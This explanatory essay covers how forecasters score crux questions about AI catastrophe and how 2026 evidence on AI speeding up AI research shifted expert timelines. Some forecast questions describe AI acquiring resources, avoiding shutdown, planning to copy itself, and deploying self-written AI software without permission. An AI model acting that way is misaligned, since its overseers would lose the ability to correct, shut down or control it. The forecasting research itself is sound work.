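The value of information is how much a person expects the answer to a question to shift their belief. Calculating it takes four numbers: the person's current estimate of the risk, the chance that the answer is yes, the risk if it is yes and the risk if it is no. Rosenberg and colleagues asked only for the first three, which determine the fourth because the two possible new estimates, weighted by their chances, must average to the current one. For example, someone who puts the risk at 20%, gives a yes a 35% chance and would then move to 28% must move to 15.7% after a no.

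Some forecasts could not be reconciled in this way. Nobody can consistently put the risk at 10% while giving a 50% chance to an event that would raise it to 30%, since that alone would make the risk at least 15%. The researchers dropped 13 incoherent forecasts, about 2% of the total.

They measured the size of each shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard quantity in information theory:

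divergence = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

Here "old" and "new" are the person's estimates before and after learning the answer, and the logarithms are to base 10. The value of information is the average of the two possible divergences, weighted by their chances:

value of information = P(yes) × divergence if yes + P(no) × divergence if no

Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and finds a crux question that has a 20% chance of resolving yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, while a no would raise it to 29.7%.

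| Answer | Chance | New estimate | Divergence | Chance × divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 6.2% | 0.0536 | 0.0107 |
| No | 80% | 29.7% | 0.0025 | 0.0020 |
| Total | | | | 0.0127 |

To put the total in context, Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the value of the most informative answer possible, from an oracle who knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. This participant expects a 25% chance that the oracle will say yes, which would raise the estimate to 100%, and a 75% chance that it will say no, which would lower the estimate to zero. The formula gives 0.244 for the oracle's answer, so the crux provides about 5% of the possible information.

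The study's questions were roughly that informative for a typical concerned participant. When the researchers took the question that was most informative for each person, the median share was 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics.

People with very low estimates can expect to learn little in absolute terms. For someone at 0.1%, the skeptics' initial median, even the oracle's answer is worth only 0.0034, about a seventieth of its value to someone at 25%. That person also can't consistently assign more than a 10% chance to soon raising their estimate above 1%, because that chance alone would put their current estimate above 0.1%. So a skeptic who expects to learn almost nothing by 2030 may be reasoning consistently rather than being stubborn.

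Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But their formula scores the second change nearly nine times as high as the first. The first scores higher only as a share of what each person could learn (5% against 0.8%). Comparisons between the camps therefore depend heavily on whether they use raw scores or shares.

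### How much a gap would narrow

The value of discrimination is how much the answer to a question is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people. For this purpose the gap is the divergence of the first person's estimate from the second's plus the divergence of the second's from the first's. If the two estimates are a and b, the sum simplifies to:

gap = (a − b) × (log(a ÷ (1 − a)) − log(b ÷ (1 − b)))

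value of discrimination = gap now − (P(yes) × gap if yes + P(no) × gap if no)

A positive value means the two people should end up closer together, and a negative one means further apart. They often disagree about the chance of a yes, so Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise. If one says 99% and the other 1%, the compromise is 50%.

In principle, the answer to a single question could resolve almost all of a disagreement. In an example from the study, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think the risk will be 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and under 1% if it doesn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, with Alice giving it a 1% chance and Bob 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove 99% of the gap between them. If the real dispute were like this, people could settle it by waiting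 a few years.

### The best question the camps shared

The study's best shared question fell far short of that. It was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models, outside a controlled environment, could acquire resources, avoid being shut down and plan how to copy themselves. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%.

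Pairing each skeptic with each concerned participant gives 121 pairs. This question, in its ten-minute or one-hour version, was the most convergent for 49 of them, while no other question due to be settled by 2030 was the most convergent for more than seven. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with "Blake" and "Yael", the pair for whom it closed the median share of the gap.

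| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Using a compromise 22% chance of a yes, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the gap to shrink by 5.35%, from 22.7 points to 21.5. (They applied the percentage fall in divergence to the gap in points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7.) An alarming finding would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly change. The gap would narrow only if years passed without such a finding and Yael became less worried.

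Even this modest narrowing depends on whose odds of a yes are right. If the chance is 31.5%, as Yael thinks, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because she can't expect the answer to lower her estimate on average. If it is 15%, as Blake thinks, the expected gap falls to about 20.9 points. The narrowing comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely a yes is, so the gap should narrow more for a pair who disagree more about that. "Riley", who is concerned, gave a yes a 55% chance, while "Flint", a skeptic, gave it 1%, and the answer should remove 23% of the gap between them.

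This suggests a rule for finding convergent questions when skeptics will barely move either way. The answer should narrow the gap if the concerned person thinks an alarming event is more likely than the skeptic does, and widen it if the concerned person thinks a reassuring event is more likely. For example, the median concerned participant gave a 65% chance that the US government would adopt at least four of twelve proposed AI policies by 2030, while the median skeptic gave 15%. Every concerned participant who forecast this question would worry less if that happened. At the compromise odds, though, it probably won't, so the answer should widen the median pair's gap by about 7%.

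The concerned participants also disagreed about what a dangerous finding by METR would mean. Some thought it would show that catastrophe was closer, because powerful AI would arrive sooner. Others would be reassured that testers had caught the problem in time, and one participant couldn't tell which effect would be stronger. The group's median estimate of the risk would stay at 25% after such a finding. The skeptics agreed more about which way it would move their estimates, and their median would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

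A skeptic who did not expect such abilities to lead to disaster pointed out that a model might pass "only barely". A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary was unsure what avoiding shutdown involved, and thought one version would take a team of human engineers, at least for models that run on specialized hardware. Someone who fears AI may picture a model resisting a powerful government, while someone who doesn't may picture one that only technically qualifies. Their conditional forecasts would then differ even if they would react identically to the same event.

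### Each camp's trust in its own people

Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether people it already trusted would change their minds.

| By 2030 | Share of possible information, concerned | Share of possible information, skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |

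The skeptics gave the second event only a 5% chance, but it would raise their median estimate from 0.1% to 1%. "Gus", a skeptic, explained that the safety researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they couldn't convince Gus now, a change in their opinion wouldn't either. Gus added that the effect would depend on why they changed their minds.

These answers show whom each camp trusts, but not what evidence would persuade anyone. If superforecasters become worried in 2029, something will have worried them, and a question about that would be more useful. Questions about trusted people can also widen the gap. The question about safety researchers was the most divergent in the study, and it should increase the median pair's disagreement by about 10%.

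The rankings also contain a lot of noise. To measure it, Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new groups of eleven from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The question about superforecasters ranked above each of the other questions in about three-quarters of the skeptics' redrawn groups. The positions of most of the skeptics' lower-ranked questions depended on who was in the group. The concerned group's top few questions stayed near the top regardless of who was drawn.

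### Questions about faster progress

Several questions concerned the feedback loop behind a fast takeoff. The most direct was whether by 2030 an AI would, without being asked, write AI software that is better at writing AI software, and deploy it without permission. The concerned group's median probability was 10% and the skeptics' was 2%.

Rosenberg and colleagues show the forecasts of the two people for whom the question had the median value of information in each camp.

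| | Pascal (concerned) | Ash (skeptic) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 75% | 10% |
| Risk now | 9% | 0.1% |
| Risk if yes | 10% | 0.12% |
| Risk if no | 6% | 0.098% |

Pascal and Ash disagreed sharply about whether this would happen, but learning the answer would not change either's estimate of the chance that AI ends civilization by more than three percentage points. Pascal already expected this to happen, so a yes would raise Pascal's estimate only a little. Ash apparently thought AI could reach this stage without becoming much more likely to end civilization. The answer should still remove about 22% of the gap between their estimates, mostly because the gap was already small and a no would lower Pascal's estimate by a third.

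The wording makes this question a poor test of takeoff speed. The answer would be no even if AI did nearly all AI research or rapidly improved its successors, as long as humans had told it to. A question about speed should leave out disobedience, which a separate question about control can cover.

A cleaner question was whether the computing power needed for the best performance on a major benchmark would fall 100-fold within a month. Most participants thought this would be a bad sign, because it probably couldn't happen unless AI was finding extraordinary ways to improve its own efficiency. The concerned group gave it about a 15% chance and the skeptics 2%. The question ranked second for convergence by the raw measure, but learning the answer would close only 1.4% of the median pair's gap.

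More familiar signs of progress were less informative. At the median, neither camp would learn anything from finding out whether US economic growth averaged at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Participants pointed out that growth had been that fast in the late 1990s, and many saw no clear connection between growth and AI risk. The median member of each camp would also learn nothing from finding out whether AI had written successful phone apps and published review articles by itself. The camps gave similar chances (65% and 70%) that AI would reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030. The median skeptic would learn nothing from the answer, and the median concerned participant would gain less than 0.5% of the possible information.

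Whether world growth will reach at least 15% in some year by 2070 was a far more informative question for the concerned group than for the skeptics. The concerned group's median share was 8.9%, the highest of any question in the study, compared with 0.02% for the skeptics. However, the answer may not be known until 2070, and participants disagreed about whether such growth would be good or bad. Learning the answer should widen the median pair's gap by about 5%.

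All of these scores measure how much people would learn about existential catastrophe. A question whose answer would greatly change someone's view of takeoff speed can score near zero if that person doesn't think speed affects the danger. Finding cruxes about takeoff requires scoring questions by how much people would learn about takeoff instead.

### The acceleration pilot

In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow at three times its 2018–2024 pace over some two-year period before 2029.

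Effective compute combines bigger computers with better methods, so measuring it means deciding when an old method and a new one perform equally well. Researchers have often compared how accurately models predict text, but that misses improvements made after initial training, such as teaching models to reason. METR instead asked participants to imagine a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value. It also asked them to assume that a team trying to match a newer model with older methods would have about three months to adapt those methods to larger computers.

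Both groups thought faster growth in physical computing power was unlikely to cause such an acceleration, and that improvements after the initial training were the most likely to speed up. METR then asked them to suppose that AI had reached various milestones by 2027. The table gives their estimates of the chance of acceleration under each assumption.

| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
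| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Over 50% | Some much more skeptical than the experts |

RE-Bench was uninformative because many participants already expected AI to beat people on it by 2027. One participant treated "superhuman coding" as the baseline scenario. Another warned that developers would train their models for the test, even if they didn't mean to, so models that scored high might not do as well on other work. A third thought the benchmark left out novelty and open-ended planning, which matter more for speeding up research.

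When the superforecasters and experts assumed that AI could succeed at month-long projects, the gap between their medians shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Almost all of the change came from the superforecasters, who seem to have seen finishing a long, open-ended project as an important ability that AI still lacked. The experts' median rose by only half a point, although it passed 50% when they assumed that AI could replace researchers altogether. They apparently saw a large difference between doing well on individual projects and doing a researcher's whole job.

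METR concluded that observing whether AI can compete with people on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The figures support this only if AI succeeds. If it fails, the superforecasters' estimate should drop below 8%, while the experts' should stay near 20% unless they thought success almost certain. For example, if the superforecasters gave success a 25% chance, and their medians are treated as one person's forecasts, their estimate after a failure would be about 5% and the gap would widen to 15 points. The question might therefore have little value of discrimination, the measure used in 2023, even though success would bring the two groups close to agreement.

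### Acceleration and its consequences

The groups were much further apart on the pilot's four extreme events, with medians of over 18% among the experts and under 0.5% among the superforecasters. The events included disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and sudden changes in energy use. METR chose them because they would be visible signs of extremely rapid growth or instability, whatever form it took.

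Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close this gap. Both groups' estimates rose by similar factors, so the superforecasters' lower estimates rose very little in absolute terms. For instance, doubling an estimate of 0.4% adds only 0.4 percentage points, while doubling an estimate of 20% adds 20.

The written explanations suggest why. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use massively. Superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether the acceleration implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would change energy use that much, because they expected technical and physical barriers and human intervention.

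Part of the remaining gap may therefore come from people imagining different futures under the same assumption. METR could test this by asking people to assume outright that AGI exists and then forecast energy use. If the forecasts converged, the groups would have been disagreeing about what acceleration implies. If the forecasts still differed, the cause would more likely be beliefs about power stations, supply chains and governments, which further measurements of AI's research ability would do little to change.

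In this sample, a feasible test could bring the groups close to agreement about speed, but even assuming an enormous acceleration did not bring them close to agreement about its consequences. This is a reason to study the consequences more, though the sample was tiny, and METR calls some of the combined figures fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. The comparison is also uneven, because participants considered several kinds of evidence about speed, while for the consequences METR varied only the pace of AI progress. Another finding, such as how quickly companies can build power stations with AI's help, might have changed their views about the consequences more.

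### Writing better cruxes

Two groups can give the same forecast and still disagree about why. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the world's largest data centers to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. The median superforecaster expected 86, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But some forecasters saw the construction boom as a bubble, while others thought that AI agents would bring companies far more revenue without more staff.

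Revenue per employee several years after the data centers open would be a better crux than the capacity in 2030, because the capacity would not show which of them was right. The survey's question about AI companies' value per employee would not show this either, because a bubble also raises valuations. Question writers can find better cruxes by reading the explanations behind matching forecasts and looking for an outcome that would differ depending on which explanation is right.

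Question writers should also say what forecasters should hold constant. Suppose the United States passes strict AI laws by 2030. The laws might reduce the risk, but their passage might also mean that AI had become alarming enough for politicians to act. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't specify which effect to consider. They believe most participants considered everything the laws' passage would reveal about the world, so a forecaster who gives a higher risk estimate if the laws pass doesn't necessarily think the laws are harmful.

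It would also help to ask about combinations of events. The 2023 participants considered each question separately, so nobody knows how they would react if several surprising events happened together. Adding up the separate scores would count some evidence twice, because an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown is also more likely to be able to write and deploy AI software on its own.

Each side could also use its own odds to calculate how much the other would learn from the answer to a question. The concerned group's odds imply that the median skeptic would learn over a hundred times as much from METR's findings about dangerous abilities as the skeptics' own odds imply. When each camp expects the answer to surprise the other, they could bet on it without having to wait until 2100 for the result.

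## Scoring the groups against what has happened

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had resolved. The questions about extinction stay open until 2100, but several of the resolved ones were about how fast AI would improve, so the institute could begin to check whether the experts or the superforecasters had the more accurate view of AI.

### Four surprises about AI

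The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the results AI systems actually achieved on four tests. MATH has competition math problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages. The fourth test is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025.

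| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The experts gave Olympiad gold nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four tests gives about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI if the results were independent. But they weren't independent, because better language models contributed to all four, and anyone who underestimated how much those models would improve would have been wrong on several tests.

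Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tons that year. The experts had forecast 60 times as much and the superforecasters 32 times as much. Perhaps the experts expected all technology to move quickly, which would explain both these misses and their better forecasts on AI. If so, their better AI forecasts are due less to special insight into AI.

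Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who always expects little change would therefore do well on most of these questions and badly on the few where a lot changed, which were mainly about AI.

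### Accuracy and views on risk

The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between participants' short-run accuracy and how dangerous they thought AI was. It sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of several risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the more accurate forecasters had tended to fear AI, or to dismiss the danger, their record would have been a reason to trust their view.

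Skill at forecasting may still help with long-run questions. Participants were similar in accuracy, which made any correlation hard to detect, and much of the score came from subjects such as nuclear weapons and carbon capture. A forecaster's record on hydrogen prices may have little to do with their judgment about AI. But the results so far give neither side grounds to claim that it has the better forecasters.

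The tournament also tested how well participants could predict each other's forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that the most worried participants did poorly, overestimating how worried others were about the distant future. This error would be evidence against their view of AI only if their peers were roughly right.

### The Olympiad forecasts of 2021

Christiano and Yudkowsky had made their own forecasts about the Olympiad during their 2021 exchange, and Christiano recorded them in a 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

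Yudkowsky came closer, though if his figure was near 16%, he also thought failure more likely than not. He gave the result at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favor Yudkowsky by about two to one. This is a modest update, and it would take several more results like this to settle an argument between them.

The result is also a poor test of their disagreement over whether AI would advance gradually or in sudden leaps. Google DeepMind had announced a silver-medal result a year earlier, so gold was the next step in a period of fast progress. Christiano had predicted gradual progress but underestimated its speed.

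### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Epoch AI reviewed another set of forecasts for the end of 2025, collected by the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress. Most of the 421 forecasters came through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome. Few were senior, but many safety specialists hold similar views.

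| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
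| Share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on benchmarks, which had surprised the tournament's participants, but they had a much shorter horizon and about two more years of evidence. They badly underestimated revenue, even though they were unusually optimistic about AI. Many had assumed it would keep growing two to three times a year, but Epoch AI estimates that it grew 4.8-fold.

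People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but were no more accurate. Those with later dates did very slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. This may be partly because people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what they mean. According to Epoch AI, Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, treats benchmarks as a guide to how close human-level AI is, while Ege Erdil expects scores to keep rising for a long time before AI can do most jobs.

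### Fast progress and accelerating progress

Suppose AI needs to gain 60 points on some index to reach human level, and another 60 to go far beyond it. One forecaster thinks it gains five points a year, so each stage will take twelve years. Another thinks it gains ten, so each will take six. If new results show that it gains ten, the first forecaster should expect human-level AI six years sooner and a takeoff six years shorter.

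But neither forecaster has learned whether the pace will change once AI does the research. Takeoff takes six years if the pace stays at ten points a year, but six months if using AI to do the research makes it twelve times as fast. High scores on MATH or at the Olympiad are consistent with either outcome. Evidence for a fast takeoff has to show that the pace is rising because of AI's contribution.

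Progress had already sped up once for a reason other than AI doing AI research. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch AI's index of general ability grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dates the change to April 2024. AI was not yet doing much of that research. Even in January 2025, it wrote only a few percent of the code that Anthropic approved.

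The likely cause was reasoning models, a new kind that companies train to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by fitting eight curves to four measures of ability and checking how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for older ones. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

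A pair of straight lines describes progress that speeds up once and then holds a steady pace. An explosion would look more like a curve that keeps getting steeper. Several such curves also fitted individual measures well, and Epoch AI couldn't rule them out. All three measures relied heavily on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to improve. The fourth measure, in which a model gets five attempts at unusual programming problems without outside tools, showed no acceleration.

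### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Detailed public reports in the autumn of 2026 reached opposite conclusions about the pace of progress at two leading companies. Google DeepMind assessed itself in October, and the main finding on pace in its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". METR assessed Anthropic in November and estimated that its progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed.

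| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | METR, with access to private data | The company |
| Main public measure | Anthropic's version of Epoch's index | The company's own index |
| Result | About 1.9 times the earlier pace | A steady pace |
| AI's role | Perhaps 80% of the current acceleration | Some parts of research automated, with humans still involved |
| What outsiders can check | The public part of the analysis; Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | The company's published account |

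Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the 1.9. METR compared the year since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and found that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace in that one year. The earlier period began about when reasoning models sped up progress, so their arrival can't explain the new increase.

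When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later gains look too large. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', in which case benchmark comparisons would understate Anthropic's progress.

Much of the acceleration is also hard to see from outside the AI companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts METR's conclusion, but grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that public models alone could support the view that there was one jump, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models rule that out. A skeptical academic and a company researcher could therefore each be reasoning well from the data they have.

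The cause is more disputed than the speed. Lorica reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. But companies also need computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which

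software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling both research labor and compute doubles progress, while doubling labor alone raises it by 46%. After allowing for extra research compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. Even if that is right, AI may have made the extra compute worth buying. But if each further speed-up needs more chips, progress can accelerate only as fast as companies can get them, which was the skeptics' main objection to a software explosion.

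Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, calculated how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. If better software and bigger training runs had each provided half of past progress, and training runs kept growing at the old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that software must improve two to three times as fast. If experiments and labor matter equally, labor must then increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

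Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore guesses that AI is now speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, close to the 12-fold speedup that staff informally report. Another METR researcher, Kwa (2026), started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa inferred only that researchers had become more than twice as productive, and some colleagues at METR disagreed even with that.

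Both sides of the takeoff debate can use Cotra's figure. If AI already does the equivalent of making researchers ten times faster, it is adding a great deal of labor to the feedback loop. But that tenfold gain in labor has only doubled the pace of progress, so the constraints on the loop are also strong.

Google's report is less detailed on this point and gives outsiders less evidence. Its section on the pace of AI research has no entry for independent testing, although its sections on biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation do. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The newest model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

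A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the report. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) says he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing abilities. Both statements can be true. If improvements keep getting harder to find, AI could do much of the research and still only keep progress at its old pace. The company may also have sped up since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing faster product releases more than faster research.

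The difference between the two companies may be real, since developers need not all accelerate at once. But we can't tell from this comparison, because the companies used different indexes and only one let outsiders examine its private data. METR could resolve much of the uncertainty by spending eleven weeks at Google DeepMind and applying the same analysis.

A difference too small to measure also decided which side of a threshold Anthropic reported. The company's safety policy sets the threshold at a twofold acceleration of research. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In early November, Anthropic wrote in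 a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed.

### The conditions in the 2025 pilot

In its 2025 pilot, METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration would be if AI passed certain milestones by 2027. By the end of 2026, AI had passed some of those milestones.

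| Milestone | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| AI beats people on RE-Bench | Apparently met by the end of 2025 |
| AI beats researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | Partly met, for software that is easy to check |
| An expert panel agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Not met |
| AI progress triples for two years before 2029 | Still open |

The RE-Bench score of 1.13 in Epoch's review was above the expert baseline, though the model had attempted only five of the seven tasks. This result should change few minds, because many of the pilot's participants already expected it.

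The month-long projects matter more, since the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18% when they assumed AI would succeed at them. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a safety researcher describes giving AI two huge programming projects in which it could test its own work. It made progress on these that would take a person 3 to 12 months. On a hard AI research problem, it made only a few days' to just over a week's progress, mostly because it was bad at finding and choosing between ideas.

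Those experiments used models from early 2026, and later models are better. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' research-related abilities were also getting harder to measure, which makes the disagreement about takeoff speed harder to settle. In 2025 interviews, AI researchers distinguished between carrying out research and knowing which research to do, and the second is much of what models still lack.

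The tripling is closer than it looks from METR's headline figure, because the pilot's baseline was the slower period from 2018 to 2024. Epoch found that the pace almost doubled in April 2024. If Anthropic's pace then rose another 1.9-fold, it is now about 3.6 times the pace of the leading models just before April 2024. The figure with all developers included is 1.4, which would make the current pace about 2.7 times the earlier one. These estimates are rough because points on an index may not convert neatly into effective compute and Epoch's comparison doesn't reach back to 2018. The faster pace would also have to last two years, and so far it has lasted one.

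Both groups should probably give the tripling a higher chance now than they did in 2025. Many specialists were surprised too. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times the old pace for 2026.

### Who changed their minds

The largest public revision came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group forecasts when AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers, roughly when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human ones and no AI. Until November, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. On November 10, all the group's forecasters said it would probably happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that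 AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, name METR's assessment as the biggest reason. They estimate it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They haven't worked out why the model was wrong, and they warn that they wrote the update quickly and it may contain errors.

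They checked the new date in several ways.

| Method | Date when AI can replace the best AI researchers |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

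Only the full model includes the feedback loop. The others extend recent trends without assuming that further automation will speed them up, and they still reach 2027 or 2028. Most of the revision is therefore about timelines. A reader who rejects the intelligence explosion could still accept the straight-line forecast, although the recent trend behind it already includes whatever help AI has given.

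The group's earlier updates in 2026 were smaller. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI was improving at long coding tasks faster than the group had expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change.

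Before METR's report, the Redwood researcher had also raised their estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. The main reason was AI's success on large software projects. The researcher had expected AI to manage tasks about four times as long when the work was easy to check, but the true figure looked more like twenty. The researcher didn't raise the estimate further partly because AI showed poor judgment on less tidy work.

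Others also revised their forecasts in November. Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

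Erdil still expected much slower progress. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Although he doubts the fast scenario, he saw a substantial chance, about 20%, that before 2029 an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert. He had earlier argued for timelines of several decades, so he may also have shortened his forecast, though the definitions could differ.

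These revisions rest partly on the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues relied heavily on METR's assessment, and so did Cotra. If the redacted material had an innocent explanation, several forecasts would have to move back at the same time. Patel's reasons and the Redwood researcher's are more independent, but they mainly concern how capable AI has become, and less whether it is speeding up its own development.

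### Whether the groups are converging

Superforecasters and the broad panel of experts now disagree less about timelines. By the spring of 2026, the gap between their ratings of AI's future importance had halved, and their median dates for AI that could do nearly all non-physical work were three years apart. Both dates are about twenty years later than the AI Futures Project's forecast for a similar milestone, though both groups gave theirs before METR's assessment. Safety specialists moved their dates earlier over the same period, so the gap between them and everyone else may not have shrunk.

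There is less evidence about takeoff, and nobody has asked all three groups about it again since METR reported. Few of the people who have written about the report dispute that AI now speeds up AI research, but they disagree about whether the speed-up will compound. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in that time. Tadepalli's analysis suggests that progress will depend on how much computing power companies can add. Another year of measurements should help resolve this, because a compounding speed-up would take Anthropic well past double its old pace, while a one-time gain would leave its current pace about the same.

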